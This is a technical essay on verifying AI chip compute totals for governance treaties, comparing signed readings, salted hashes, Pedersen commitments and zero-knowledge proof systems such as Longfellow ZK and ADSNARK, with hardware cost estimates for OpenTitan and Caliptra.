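The idea of checking signatures inside a proof came before any practical way to do it. In 2015, Backes, Barbosa and colleagues formalised it in *ADSNARK* for any situation with three parties: a trusted source that signs data, a prover that holds the data, and a verifier that should learn only the result of a calculation. Their examples were smart meters, health sensors for insurance customers, and company accounts certified by a bookkeeper. In compute governance, the chip is the source and the operator is the prover.

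Their generic construction starts with a circuit for the calculation alone. The source signs each value together with a public label, which for a chip would be its number and the period. A larger circuit accepts only if the original circuit accepts and every value has a valid signature for its label. Any general-purpose proof system of the right type can handle the larger circuit, and the source can sign values before anyone has chosen a calculation.

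To produce an acceptable proof, a prover must know hidden inputs that satisfy the larger circuit. If the source never signed one of the values, the prover must have forged a signature, which a secure signature scheme prevents. If the source signed all of them, the result is true of the source's own data. Backes and colleagues also require the data to stay hidden from a verifier that knows the signing keys, or even chose them. An operator would want that protection if it suspected its chip supplier of passing keys to the verifier.

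Backes and colleagues nevertheless called the construction "not very practical". Common signature schemes all hash the message, and a single run of SHA-1, an older and simpler hash function than SHA-256, took about 24,000 multiplications in a circuit. Schemes that avoid hashing didn't help much, because their arithmetic uses a different field from the proof system's. RSA-type schemes use numbers of about 3,000 bits, and lattice schemes use a much smaller modulus than the proof system's, so either every step needs an extra reduction or the lattices have to grow. Backes and colleagues considered a thousand multiplications per signature a very optimistic minimum. One month of a household's electricity readings requires about a thousand signatures, and they judged that this could take a prohibitive amount of computation. They then designed a faster scheme, in which the source signs something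 other than the plain value.

Their estimate has held up better than their conclusion. Frigo and shelat's circuit for one ECDSA signature still has more than 20,000 gates, but the prover now needs far less computation per gate.

### A proof system in the curve's own field

Frigo and shelat kept the signature and changed the proof system. Their system calculates modulo p, the prime used for coordinates on P-256, which is the standard curve that phones use for ECDSA. Multiplying two coordinates therefore takes one multiplication in the circuit. In their 2025 talk, they said this reduced the number of values the prover has to commit to by a factor of about 50.

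Earlier designers avoided the P-256 field because it doesn't support large number theoretic transforms, which many proof systems use to evaluate a polynomial quickly at many points. A transform of size 2^k needs a number whose powers first return to 1 after 2^k steps, and proof systems need a large size, such as 2^20. Modulo a prime p, such a number exists only if 2^k divides p − 1. For example, modulo 17 there is a cycle of 16 steps, because 17 − 1 = 16, but modulo 11 the longest cycle whose length is a power of two has only 2 steps, because 11 − 1 = 2 × 5. P-256 is also limited to 2 steps, because its p − 1 is divisible by 2 only once.

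Frigo and shelat avoid this problem by running the transform on pairs of numbers, which add and multiply much like complex numbers. The relevant number is then p² − 1, which for p = 11 is 120, divisible by 8. For P-256, it is divisible by 2^97, far more than any circuit needs. The transform takes about four times as much computation as it would with a convenient prime of the same size.

(The same calculation gives 2^33 for P-384, the larger standard curve, so the method should also suit chips that sign with that curve, although somebody would have to write and test the circuit.)

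They also reduced the amount of data that goes through the transform, by combining two older methods. The first, called sumcheck, lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of 0 and 1. Take f(a, b) = 2a + 3ab. Its four values are 0, 2, 0 and 5, which add up to 7. The check runs like this:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 7 and sends 7a, which is f added up over b alone.
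2. The verifier checks that 7a gives 7 in total for a = 0 and a = 1. It then picks a random value, say a = 4, which leaves the claim 28.
3. The prover sends f(4, b) = 8 + 12b, whose values for b = 0 and b = 1 are 8 and 20, or 28 together.
4. The verifier picks b = 5 and calculates f(4, 5) itself. The result is 68, and so is 8 + 12 × 5.

A prover that starts with a false sum has to give a false answer in every round, and with 77-digit numbers a random pick will almost certainly expose it. To apply this to a circuit, Frigo and shelat arrange the gates in layers, where every value is a sum of products of values from the layer before. Each sumcheck turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the inputs is left.

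Sumcheck alone would leak information about the inputs, so the prover masks its messages and uses a second method, Ligero, to prove in zero knowledge that the unmasked messages would have satisfied the verifier. Ligero needs the computationally heavy transform, but it commits only to the inputs and the masked messages, not to every value in the circuit. According to the talk, this shrinks the commitment by a factor of 25 to 100.

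The hash is still a problem because SHA-256 works on individual bits, which does not suit arithmetic modulo a large prime. It runs almost ten times faster in a binary field, a number system built from bits. Frigo and shelat therefore use two circuits, one in each field, and must ensure that the prover uses the same e in both. Each circuit calculates a tag a·e + b and compares it with the same public value. The prover first commits to e and to its share of the key (a, b), and the verifier then reveals the other share. The key is split because a verifier who chose all of it could work out e from the tag, and a prover who chose all of it could find a key that gives two different hashes the same tag.

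This technique helps only when the message is longer than a few blocks. A usage record takes one block, so a circuit for chips could probably do everything modulo p and leave out the tags.

Frigo and shelat's proof system would also suit a treaty between rivals because it needs no trusted setup and its program is small enough for both sides to inspect. A trusted setup is a ceremony to generate shared parameters, which some proof systems require in exchange for much shorter proofs. Frigo and shelat thought such a ceremony too hard to organise among the many issuers of driving licences, and it would hardly be easier among states that distrust each other. Their system relies only on a hash function. In *libZK*, Frigo, shelat and colleagues (2026) count just over 1,100 lines of code for each of the program's two main parts.

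A quantum computer could forge the ECDSA signatures that the proof covers, but there is no known way for it to break the hash function. Frigo and colleagues have therefore also built a circuit for ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, although its proofs take much longer. A future chip could sign plain readings with ML-DSA and keep the rest of the design, whereas changing the signature scheme would not be enough for a design that uses Pedersen commitments.

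### From a paper to digital wallets

The system, now called Longfellow, has moved quickly into use. Google published the code in July 2025 and, in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, offered it to EU member states for their digital identity wallets. The same month, Stapelberg (2025) reported in *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner for EU age assurance* that Germany's savings banks, which have more than 50 million customers, would offer age verification through a digital wallet. By September 2025, two panels of outside experts were reviewing the system's security, according to Google's *Longfellow ZK* project page.

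By July 2026 a journal had published the paper, and the non-profit Internet Security Research Group had finished a second implementation whose output matches the first bit for bit. Frigo and colleagues also reported a rewrite in Rust and formal verification of some parts. They quote the EU's technical specification for age verification, in which the scheme is a planned experimental feature. One advantage listed in the specification is that issuers don't have to change their process or the credential, which is also the argument for leaving chips alone. In September, Shelat (2026) announced in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world* that Google was giving the library to the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance so that no single company would control it.

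Standardisation has been slower. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, gets advice on cryptography from the Crypto Forum Research Group. The IETF's minutes for November 2025 record a suggestion that the group set Longfellow aside until an IETF protocol explicitly needed it. Frigo and shelat carried on with their draft, *Longfellow ZK* (2026), which describes the proof system but leaves the circuits and security parameters to companion documents. In October 2026, members were debating on the IETF mailing list a formal call to adopt the next version.

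The most reassuring part of this record for AI chips is that the hardest pieces of the circuit, SHA-256 and ECDSA on P-256, are already in software that many outsiders have reason to attack. The record is less informative about scale. Longfellow's designers had in mind a phone that proves one or two signatures to a website, and the ECDSA tests that Frigo and colleagues presented in July 2026 covered at most three signatures at a time, while the example fleet has 300,000.

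### A proof with a second curve and no circuit

A newer proposal, *Schnorr-Type Proofs of Possession for ECDSA Device Binding*, avoids circuits. Celi, Lehmann and colleagues submitted it to the IETF as a draft in July 2026. It is also for phones whose secure elements can sign only with ECDSA on P-256. When the owner shows a credential, the verifier sends a fresh random message and the secure element signs it. The phone then proves that it holds a valid signature without revealing its public key, which websites could otherwise use to recognise the phone again.

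The method depends on a second curve, the Tom curve, whose number of points equals p, the modulus for P-256 coordinates. A Pedersen commitment on the Tom curve holds a number modulo p, so the prover can commit to P-256 coordinates and prove relations between them without emulating arithmetic modulo p.

Celi and colleagues first divide the signature equation by x. With z = s/x, it becomes

z·K = (e/x)·G + Q.

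The signed message is public, and the phone reveals K, which is new for every signature. So (e/x)·G is also public, and only z and Q are secret. The prover commits to the point Z = z·K and proves two things about it.

One claim to prove is that Z is the sum of Q and the public point (e/x)·G. Three equations define the addition of two points on a curve. They relate the points' coordinates to the slope of the line through them, and the prover shows that the committed numbers satisfy all three.

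The prover must also show that Z is a multiple of K. It picks a random number w, commits to w·K and (w − z)·K, and proves that the second plus Z equals the first. The verifier then asks for one of the two multipliers, w or w − z. Either looks random by itself, but a prover that could supply both would have to know z. A cheating prover passes one round with probability one half, so Celi and colleagues recommend 128 rounds in parallel.

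They present this as a conservative alternative to circuits, built from well-understood parts, and they have published working code. But the draft is unfinished and does not yet specify exactly which data go into the hash that replaces the verifier's random choices when the proof has to work as a single message. The method also assumes that a less-studied curve is secure, and a quantum computer could produce false proofs. The quantum risk matters greatly to Frigo and colleagues, who argue against new uses of elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) on the grounds that "Deploying (new) ECC crypto in 2026 is not responsible".

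The draft hides the wrong thing for counter readings, because the verifier already knows the chips' public keys and must not see the signed message. If e were public, the verifier could find the reading by guessing, so e must be kept secret along with z.

With Q public, part of the task is simpler. The equation can be written as z·K − (e/x)·G = Q, where each secret number multiplies a public point. A standard proof for such relations works on P-256 itself, so the operator would not need the Tom curve.

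But that proof alone wouldn't show that the chip signed anything, because anyone can choose K as a suitable combination of G and Q and then calculate an e and z that fit the equation. However, a forger can't find a record whose hash is that e. The operator would therefore also have to prove that e is the SHA-256 hash of a record with the right chip number and period, that the reading in this record is the one that goes into the total, and that both proofs use the same e. SHA-256 lacks the algebraic structure that a circuit-free proof needs, so the operator would still need a circuit, but only for the hash and the record, not for the curve.

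## Designs that combine the two

Signed commitments and signed readings differ in what the chip signs and where the signature is checked. The chip may sign a Pedersen commitment or the plain reading. The verifier may check the signature in the clear, or the operator may prove inside a circuit that it is valid. Designers can make these choices separately, and a chip could also sign something else, such as a salted hash.

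The choices affect each other because the verifier can check a signature in the clear only if it may see what the chip signed. If a plain reading must stay secret, the circuit has to check the signature instead. The table shows the main combinations for the example fleet, which has 10,000 chips and produces 300,000 readings.

| What the chip signs | Where the check takes place | Chip's work | Operator's work | Verifier's work |
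|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | In the clear | Count and sign | Hand over every reading | Check 300,000 signatures and add up the readings |
| Plain reading | In the circuit | Count and sign | Prove 300,000 hashes and signatures, and the sum | Check one proof |
| Salted hash | In the clear | Also draw a salt and hash | Open 300,000 hashes in the circuit and prove the sum | Check 300,000 signatures and one proof |
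| Salted hash | In the circuit | Also draw a salt and hash | Open 300,000 hashes and prove 300,000 signatures, and the sum | Check one proof |
| Pedersen commitment | In the clear | Also make a commitment | Make one range proof | Check 300,000 signatures, multiply the commitments and check one proof |
| Pedersen commitment | In the circuit | Also make a commitment | Prove 300,000 signatures and the sum | Check one proof |
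| Salted digest of a month's readings | In the clear | Collect 30 readings, then salt, hash and sign once | Open 10,000 longer hashes and prove the sum | Check 10,000 signatures and one proof |
| Plain digest of a month's readings | In the circuit | Collect 30 readings, then hash and sign once | Prove 10,000 longer hashes and signatures, and the sum | Check one proof |
| Disguised mask (ADSNARK) | In the clear | Also derive a mask and tag the reading | Prove the rule, with no hash or signature in the circuit | Check 300,000 signatures and a proof that grows with the fleet |
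| Plain reading, for a separate device | In the device | Count and sign | Run the devices and make one range proof | Trust the devices, check their signatures and one proof |

If the chip signs a salted hash or a Pedersen commitment, checking the signature in the circuit brings back the very work that hiding the reading could save. It makes sense only for an operator that also wants to conceal which chip sent which report. (Chips could instead use a signature scheme such as BBS+, which lets the holder of a signature prove possession without a general-purpose circuit, but they would need new cryptography for it.)

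### Signing a salted hash

With salted hashes, the protocol runs like this:

1. At the end of a period, the chip draws a random 32-byte salt and calculates the SHA-256 hash of the salt and the reading.
2. It signs the hash together with its identity and the period, and passes the reading, the salt, the hash and the signature to the operator.
3. The operator sends the hashes and signatures to the verifier, who checks the signatures in the clear and makes sure there is exactly one hash for each chip and period.
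4. The operator proves in a circuit that it knows a salt and a reading behind every hash, that each reading lies between 0 and m, and that the readings add up to less than L.

The salt and the reading take 40 bytes, which fit in one SHA-256 block. The circuit for plain readings also hashes one block per report, so with this design the operator does the same amount of hashing and avoids all the elliptic-curve arithmetic. The chip has to generate a random number and run a hash function that it probably needs for signing anyway.

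But the operator has to open all 300,000 hashes inside the circuit, because it can't combine them as it could Pedersen commitments. Poseidon, a hash function that suits circuits much better than SHA-256, could reduce this work, but the chip might then need two hash functions, one to hide the reading and one for signing.

The salted hash looks better if the scheme has to withstand quantum computers, which threaten Pedersen commitments but not, as far as anyone knows, SHA-256. If the chip switches to ML-DSA signatures, the verifier checks them outside the circuit, so the circuit stays the same. With plain readings, the operator would have to prove in the circuit that the signatures are valid.

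The salt needs the same care as a blinding value, since anyone who can predict it can find the reading by trial and error.

### One signature for many readings

A chip could also sign once a month. It would hash its 30 daily readings together with one salt and sign the result, so the fleet would produce 10,000 signatures instead of 300,000. The chip would also do less hashing, because the readings, the salt, the chip's number and the first period total 280 bytes and take five SHA-256 blocks, compared with 30 blocks for 30 separate reports.

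Batching helps most when the circuit checks the signatures, because each check adds so much work. The chip also needs no salt in that case, since the verifier never sees the digest. Pedersen commitments can share a signature too, as they do in the billing scheme of Jawurek and colleagues.

If the verifier wanted only a monthly total, the chip could report once a month. A batch of daily readings is useful if the operator may later have to prove weekly totals or answer questions about a particular day.

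If a chip that signs one digest for a 30-day batch fails on the 20th, it never signs that digest, and the verifier would have to assume the maximum, m, for all 30 days. To avoid this, the chip could sign a running digest every evening, made from the previous digest and the new reading, and the operator would use only the last one. An operator would gain nothing by withholding later digests and claiming the chip had broken, because every missing day counts as m. The running digest requires hashing one block a day, so it no longer reduces hashing, but the proof still needs only one signature per batch.

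Batching also complicates spot checks, since the operator can't open one reading in a simple digest without revealing the other 29. A hash tree solves this. The chip hashes each reading with its own salt, hashes the results in pairs until one root is left, and signs it. The operator can then open one reading by revealing its salt and about five other hashes. But the circuit would have to process 88 blocks per chip instead of five, with one block for each of the 30 readings and two for each of the tree's 29 pairs.

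### Signed photographs

The closest published comparison between signing a hash and signing a commitment is about photographs. Leica, Sony and Nikon have developed cameras that can sign their pictures under a standard from the industry coalition C2PA. Newspapers usually crop or shrink a picture before they publish it, and the signature then no longer matches. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh, 2024) lets the editor prove in zero knowledge that the published picture comes from a signed original with only permitted changes. The camera corresponds to the chip, the editor to the operator, and the reader's browser to the verifier.

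Their system has one mode for weak signers, such as cameras. The camera treats the picture as a long list of numbers from 0 to 255 and multiplies it by a public random matrix with 128 rows. This lattice-based hash shrinks a 90 MB picture to 4 KB. The camera then hashes the result to 32 bytes with Poseidon and signs it with an ordinary scheme such as ECDSA. Multiplying by a public matrix is far easier to prove than SHA-256. But if the list could contain large numbers, anyone could find a second list with the same hash by solving linear equations, so the editor must also prove that every number is at most 255.

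The other mode is for signers with ample computing power, such as companies that generate images with AI. The signer finds a polynomial that takes the pixels as its values at agreed points, then signs a short commitment to it. The editor's proof system already works with committed polynomials, so the editor can link its proof to the signed polynomial by showing that the values match. The circuit then covers only the edit, and the browser checks the signature outside the proof.

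Datta and colleagues measured the signer's work for a 30-megapixel picture. FRI and KZG are polynomial commitments. FRI is based on hash functions and KZG on elliptic curves.

| What the signer calculates | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | 1.71 s | 0.003 GB |
| Lattice-based hash | 4.24 s | 0.003 GB |
| Polynomial commitment (FRI) | 19.84 s | 18.90 GB |
| Polynomial commitment (KZG) | 52.46 s | 14.88 GB |

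The measurements come from a virtual machine with 12 processor cores and 131 GB of memory, so a camera would be slower and would not have enough memory for the commitments.

A signed polynomial commitment saves the editor most of the proving time, because the editor only has to prove the edit, which took between one and six minutes. Without it, the editor also has to prove the lattice-based hash, which took 24 minutes, or 60 minutes in a version that cuts the browser's checking time from about three minutes to a fifth of a second.

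*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) keeps both modes but changes the type of polynomial to avoid the transforms that use so much memory. On a laptop with 36 GB of memory, it could prove a crop of a 33-megapixel picture, including the hash, in 6.6 minutes using 27 GB. VerITAS ran out of memory on the same laptop with anything above 4 megapixels.

They also reduced the work the signer does to make a commitment. Their fastest type of commitment took 4.18 seconds and 10.19 GB of memory, and another took 85.58 seconds and 29.74 GB. The lattice-based hash in VerITAS took about as long as the fastest type, though on different hardware. However, the fastest type has very large proofs. Greiner and colleagues report a proof of about 363 MB for the 33-megapixel crop, which took a minute to check.

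These results don't rule out commitments on an AI chip, because a reading is much smaller than a picture. A picture is 90 MB and a reading is eight bytes, about 11 million times less. The signer of a picture needs gigabytes of memory because it handles polynomials with 30 million values, whereas a Pedersen commitment to one reading involves only a handful of large numbers.

The operator would also save less than the editor, since most of the editor's saving comes from not proving a hash of 90 MB. Even the lattice-based hash loses its advantage with short messages. Datta and colleagues found that Poseidon alone was faster to prove for pictures of up to about 10,000 pixels, and a chip's 30 readings take as much space as 80 pixels.

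For photographs, it hardly matters where the signature is checked, because checking an ECDSA signature inside the proof added only 45 seconds to the 24 or 60 minutes for the hash. But the fleet has 300,000 short messages, each with its own signature. At 45 seconds per signature, the same machine would need about five months to check them all inside the proof.

### Masked tags instead of signatures in the circuit

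After Backes and colleagues had rejected signatures in circuits as impractical, they designed ADSNARK's own scheme, which needs neither a signature check nor a hash in the circuit. The source of the data, here the chip, has a secret number κ. It also has a secret seed, from which it derives a new mask φ for each label, meaning each combination of chip number and period. It gives the operator the reading v along with a tag

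μ = φ + κ · v

where the arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

For example, with the prime 101 and κ = 7, a reading of 3 with the mask 20 gets the tag 20 + 7 × 3 = 41, and a reading of 4 with the mask 50 gets the tag 50 + 7 × 4 = 78. The tags add up to 119, which is 18 modulo 101. The masks add up to 70 and the readings to 7, so the correct tag for the total is 70 + 7 × 7, which is also 18 modulo 101. To claim a total of 6, the operator would need the tag 11, which it can't calculate without κ. It can't work out κ from its tags because each one includes a new mask that it doesn't know.

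The same check works for any weighted sum, which is enough even for complicated rules. In the proof system that Backes and colleagues started from, the verifier uses the known inputs only to calculate one weighted sum, with weights that depend on the circuit. In ADSNARK the inputs are secret, so the operator calculates this sum in a hidden form and does the same with the tags. The verifier checks that the two results are consistent, and the rest of the proof shows that the inputs satisfy the rule.

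The verifier can do this without knowing κ or the masks. The chip publishes κ · P, where P is a point on an elliptic curve, and signs φ · P together with the label. The verifier checks these signatures in the clear, then tests the equation on the disguised numbers using pairings, operations that can compare products of hidden numbers. A mask doesn't depend on the reading, so the chip could prepare and sign its masks before the month begins. It would then need only one multiplication and one addition to make the tag at the end of each period.

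Backes and colleagues ran a test with 1,000 readings and a rule of about 50,000 multiplications. The proof took 20 seconds, compared with 491 seconds when the circuit checked the signatures. They assumed that each signature check needed only 1,000 multiplications, which favoured the slower method. They found a similar gap for electricity bills.

The scheme has drawbacks for a fleet of chips. A proof that anyone can check must include 128 bytes for every reading, or about 38 MB in the example. A verifier that knows the chips' secret keys doesn't need these data, and the readings still stay private. But this verifier could forge tags, so it couldn't use the proof to convince another country, and an operator that stole the keys from it could invent readings.

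Each chip should also have its own κ, because an operator that extracted a shared κ from one chip could change the readings of every other chip. But the version of ADSNARK for several sources adds three group elements and further checks for each source. Backes and colleagues expected only a few sources, such as a GPS receiver and another sensor in the same car, while the fleet has 10,000 chips.

A chip must also never tag two different readings for the same period. In the small example, readings of 3 and 4 with the same mask of 20 would have the tags 41 and 48, which differ by κ. The security proof assumes that no label occurs twice, and the chip's hardware would have to guarantee this even if the operator could cut the power at any moment.

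ADSNARK needs a trusted setup for each circuit, and a quantum computer could break it. Pedersen commitments are simpler for a compute total, so masked tags would be worth using only for rules that a sum can't express.

### A separate device that makes the commitments

Another way to keep new cryptography out of the chip is to put it in a separate device in the same server or rack. The chip signs its plain reading and sends it to the device. The device checks the signature, makes a Pedersen commitment to the reading and signs the commitment with its own key. The protocol then continues as if the chip had made the commitment.

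With one device for every eight chips, the example fleet would need 1,250 devices. Each device could also add up its eight readings before committing, so the verifier would have to check only 37,500 signatures a month. If a better commitment scheme were developed, the operator could replace the devices without replacing the chips.

The problem is that both sides have to trust one more piece of hardware. The verifier has to trust it to commit to the numbers the chips signed, and the operator has to trust it not to pass the readings on. A doctored device could understate the work of all its chips, and their genuine signatures wouldn't reveal this because the verifier never sees them.

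Random checks could reduce this risk if the device commits to each reading separately and the operator keeps the signed readings. After receiving all the commitments, the verifier would pick some of them at random, and the operator would prove in a circuit that each contains the number the chip signed. Suppose the devices hide a tenth of the fleet's work. Even if they report zero for chips that ran at full speed all day, they have to falsify about 10,500 readings, or 3.5 per cent. A sample of 300 would miss every one of them less than once in 40,000 attempts. The operator would then have to prove only 300 signatures instead of 300,000. (No published design for AI chips seems to work this way.)

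A single collector for the whole fleet would be the nearest equivalent to the camera. It would hold 300,000 readings, fewer than the pixels in a half-megapixel picture. Greiner and colleagues' fast version produced a complete proof for a picture of that size in 3.6 seconds. The collector could sign one polynomial commitment to all the readings. The range proof would take more work, since readings go up to 86 million and colour values only to 255. A larger worry is that whoever controlled the collector could falsify the entire total.

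### Hashes from network taps

It is also possible to leave the chips out of it entirely. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes taps on the network cables that connect groups of AI servers to the outside. The taps, not the chips, produce the signed hashes:

1. A tap copies the traffic and hashes it in groups of packets, without interpreting the contents.
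2. It sends the hashes out through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the operator and the verifier receive the same data.
3. The operator calculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else. It keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and lists what each part contains.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre.
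5. At least three computers from different supply chains, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the work and compare their results. Only the agreed verdict leaves the room.

Zero-knowledge proofs are the "tentative plan B", to be used if they become practical enough to replace the isolated computers. The design would then resemble the one with salted hashes, because the verifier would check signed hashes in the clear and the operator would open some of them in a circuit.

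It is still an open question how much traffic should share one hash and how best to deliver the hashes. Cankaya suggests that the taps could sign the root of a growing hash tree, so that the verifier would notice if anyone dropped a hash in transit. AI chips could do the same with their reports.

Taps can be installed in existing data centres. Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed in weeks or months and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya also argues against waiting for an AI chip that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical doping of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

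Taps record traffic, not operations, though, so they measure total compute only indirectly. Someone has to rerun the work behind the traffic or prove it in a circuit. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (word fragments). The GPU that produced the proof could probably have run the pass in less than a second.

The verifier therefore has to rely on samples. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, it can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the reports are false. A secure counter would give an exact figure with far less work, but Cankaya doubts that such figures are enough. A state could stay within a limit on total training compute and still use its chips for a forbidden purpose, which is why the taps record evidence of each workload.

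## What each design adds to the chip

Both designs need a secure counter and a signing key that the operator can't extract. They differ in what the chip has to do between reading the counter and signing.

### The work for one reading

To sign a plain reading, the chip hashes a 16-byte record and makes one ECDSA signature. Nearly all the computation in the signature is a scalar multiplication, k·G. On a 256-bit curve, this takes several hundred point additions and doublings, so the number of scalar multiplications roughly measures how much computation the chip does.

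A commitment takes two more of them. In the notation for curves, C = g^v · h^r becomes C = v·G + r·H, where the points G and H correspond to g and h. The chip calculates v·G and r·H, adds the two points and signs the result. It also needs a new blinding value for every reading, and the operator has to end up with the same value. On P-256, the two designs compare like this:

| Per reading | Signed plain reading | Signed commitment |
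|---|---|---|
| Hashing | 16 bytes, one SHA-256 block | 41 bytes, one SHA-256 block |
| Scalar multiplications | 1 | 3 |
| Separate point additions | 0 | 1 |
| Secret numbers to generate | k | k and r |
| Data for the operator | 80 bytes | 145 bytes, or 80 if the operator can derive r and C |

A daily reading v has at most 27 bits, compared with 256 for r, so computing v·G could take about a tenth as long as computing r·H. The total time would then be closer to that of two scalar multiplications than three.

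The gap grows if the chip reports several numbers. For example, a treaty might give different weights to operations in four number formats, with the chip keeping a counter for each. The plain record would grow to 40 bytes but still take one hash block and one signature, while four commitments would take eight scalar multiplications. Packing all four readings into a single commitment, using four different versions of G, would reduce the eight multiplications to five, but the verifier could not then apply the weights without the operator's help.

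### A key that replaces the blinding values

Microsoft's guide for meter manufacturers gives the details of Rial and Danezis's shared-key method. The meter and the customer share a 20-byte key K. For each half-hour, the meter derives a blinding value and an encryption key from K, then commits to the reading and encrypts it. Each reading takes three key derivations, three modular operations (two exponentiations and a multiplication) and one encryption, according to the guide. At the end of a day, week or month, the meter signs the whole batch of commitments and time slots with one 256-byte signature.

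The meter sends the time slots, the encrypted readings and the signature, but not the commitments, which the customer's device can recalculate. Each commitment is 256 bytes, so a day's 48 would take 12,288 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for the time slots and readings. The signature adds 66.7 per cent to the size of the time slots and readings in a daily batch, 9.6 per cent in a weekly batch and 2.2 per cent in a monthly one. The meter in Jawurek and colleagues' design also sends its commitments and blinding values, which brings the total to 27,284 bytes a day, about 70 times as much as the readings alone.

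Data centres have no such shortage of bandwidth. If the operator of the example fleet forwards every commitment and signature, the verifier receives about 32 MB a month. For an AI chip, the shared key is useful mainly because the chip no longer needs good random numbers for every commitment.

But K has to get into the chip, and Jawurek and colleagues warn that an extra input channel makes a secure module considerably more expensive to build and verify. The guide suggests that the meter can instead generate K itself and show it to the customer on a display or label. A chip could likewise generate K at installation and give it to the operator, provided nobody else sees it, since K unlocks every reading.

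### From 71 seconds to a few milliseconds

Published times for one commitment differ by a factor of more than 50,000. On a 2.53 GHz laptop processor, Jawurek and colleagues made 96 commitments in 126 milliseconds, or 1.3 milliseconds each. They stored precomputed powers of g and h, which works because g and h don't change between commitments. With Java's built-in function, the 96 commitments took 174 milliseconds.

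The slow results come from *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* (Eccles and Halak, 2017), which timed commitments and signatures on three computers. Ed25519 is a common signature scheme on a 256-bit curve.

| Computer | One commitment | One Ed25519 signature |
|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi B+ (700 MHz) | 71 s | 2.2 ms |
| Novena (1.2 GHz) | 25.8 s | 0.67 ms |
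| Desktop PC | 1.14 s | 0.05 ms |

The comparison on small devices is unfair to commitments, because the ones measured use ordinary numbers of 2,048 to 4,094 bits instead of a curve. Eccles and Halak also let r be as long as those numbers, although 256 bits would be enough. Jawurek and colleagues used 1,024-bit numbers and a 160-bit r. Scaling their time for Java's built-in function up to 4,094-bit numbers gives about 0.6 seconds, roughly half of what Eccles and Halak measured on the desktop. Most of the slowness therefore seems to come from the choice of group and the oversized r.

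An Ed25519 signature takes one scalar multiplication, so a commitment on the same curve should take the Raspberry Pi about 5 milliseconds, not 71 seconds. Jawurek and colleagues note that a meter can make its commitments on the curve it already uses for ECDSA.

### Engines for elliptic curves

An AI chip would probably do this work in its root of trust, the small protected part that holds keys and checks firmware. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, for their guarantee processor. OpenTitan's *Introduction to OTBN* gives cycle counts for a programmable cryptography unit. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains Caliptra, gives cycle counts for an engine whose operations are built into the circuit.

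The table adds two full scalar multiplications for each commitment. For Caliptra, it uses the key generation time, which is almost entirely one scalar multiplication. OpenTitan's clock speed of 100 MHz is an assumption.

| Engine and curve | Signing a plain reading | Extra time for a commitment | Extra load at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra, P-384, 400 MHz | 2.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 0.5% |
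| OpenTitan, P-256, 100 MHz | 7.0 ms | 13.4 ms | 1.3% |
| OpenTitan, P-384, 100 MHz | 17.0 ms | 32.7 ms | 3.3% |

In each case a commitment roughly triples the time per reading, but each reading still takes very little time. At one reading a day, Caliptra would run for an extra 0.14 seconds a month. At one reading a second, it would run for an extra six and a half minutes a day, and the chip's AI cores could keep running during that time.

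Signing every reading would produce 26 billion signatures a month across the example fleet, so chips that report every second would sign in batches. For an hour of 3,600 plain readings, the chip hashes about 29 KB and signs once, which takes Caliptra a few milliseconds. With commitments, it needs 7,200 scalar multiplications, which take more than 16 seconds. This is less than half a per cent of the hour, but thousands of times the work of the plain design. The chip could avoid this by adding up the hour's readings before committing, if nobody needs the per-second detail.

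Silicon area is not an obstacle either. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) estimates that a compact ECDSA circuit needs about 9,000 gates, or 40,000 transistors, which is one two-millionth of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie's circuit only checks signatures and holds no secrets, so a circuit that signs and hides its key would be larger. Even at 100 times the size, it would use only 0.005 per cent of the H100's transistors.

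### Making commitments on an engine built for signatures

OpenTitan's unit is programmable, so adding commitments requires only new code. Caliptra's engine supports a fixed set of operations (key generation, signing, verification and key exchange).

Verification comes closest to computing a commitment, because it calculates a·G + b·Q for a point Q that the caller supplies. If Q is H, the result is a Pedersen commitment C. But the engine returns only the first coordinate, which is the same for C and −C. Since −C commits to −v, an operator that could choose between the two could subtract its chips' work from the total. CHIPS Alliance also left verification out of its analysis of leaks, because verification normally handles only public numbers.

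Key generation looks more promising. The engine derives a private key from a seed and a second input, then multiplies G by that key and returns both coordinates of the resulting point. If designers swap the roles of G and H, so that G is multiplied by the blinding value r, one call produces both r and r·G. An operator that knows the seed can derive the same r. The firmware would still have to calculate v·H, which it could do in at most 27 point additions with a stored table of multiples of H. In principle, Caliptra could therefore make commitments without new hardware.

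### The expensive part

If the chip is unprotected, the operator may be able to work out the signing key by measuring the chip's power consumption or radio emissions while it signs. One of Caliptra's defences adds a random multiple of the group's size to each secret multiplier. This changes the steps each time without changing the result, but makes the scalar multiplication take 50 per cent longer. In tests by CHIPS Alliance, measurements of 20,000 signatures revealed nothing about the private key. OpenTitan's developers found that their first version leaked the number of leading zeros in k, and fixed it. The plain design needs all these protections too, since it has the same key.

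The commitment's secrets, v and r, need less protection than the key because the operator, who is in the best position to attack the chip, already knows them. The remaining threat is from outsiders, such as an inspector with instruments near the servers. If designers do apply Caliptra's defence to v, the multiplier grows from 27 bits to 576, which eliminates the saving from short readings.

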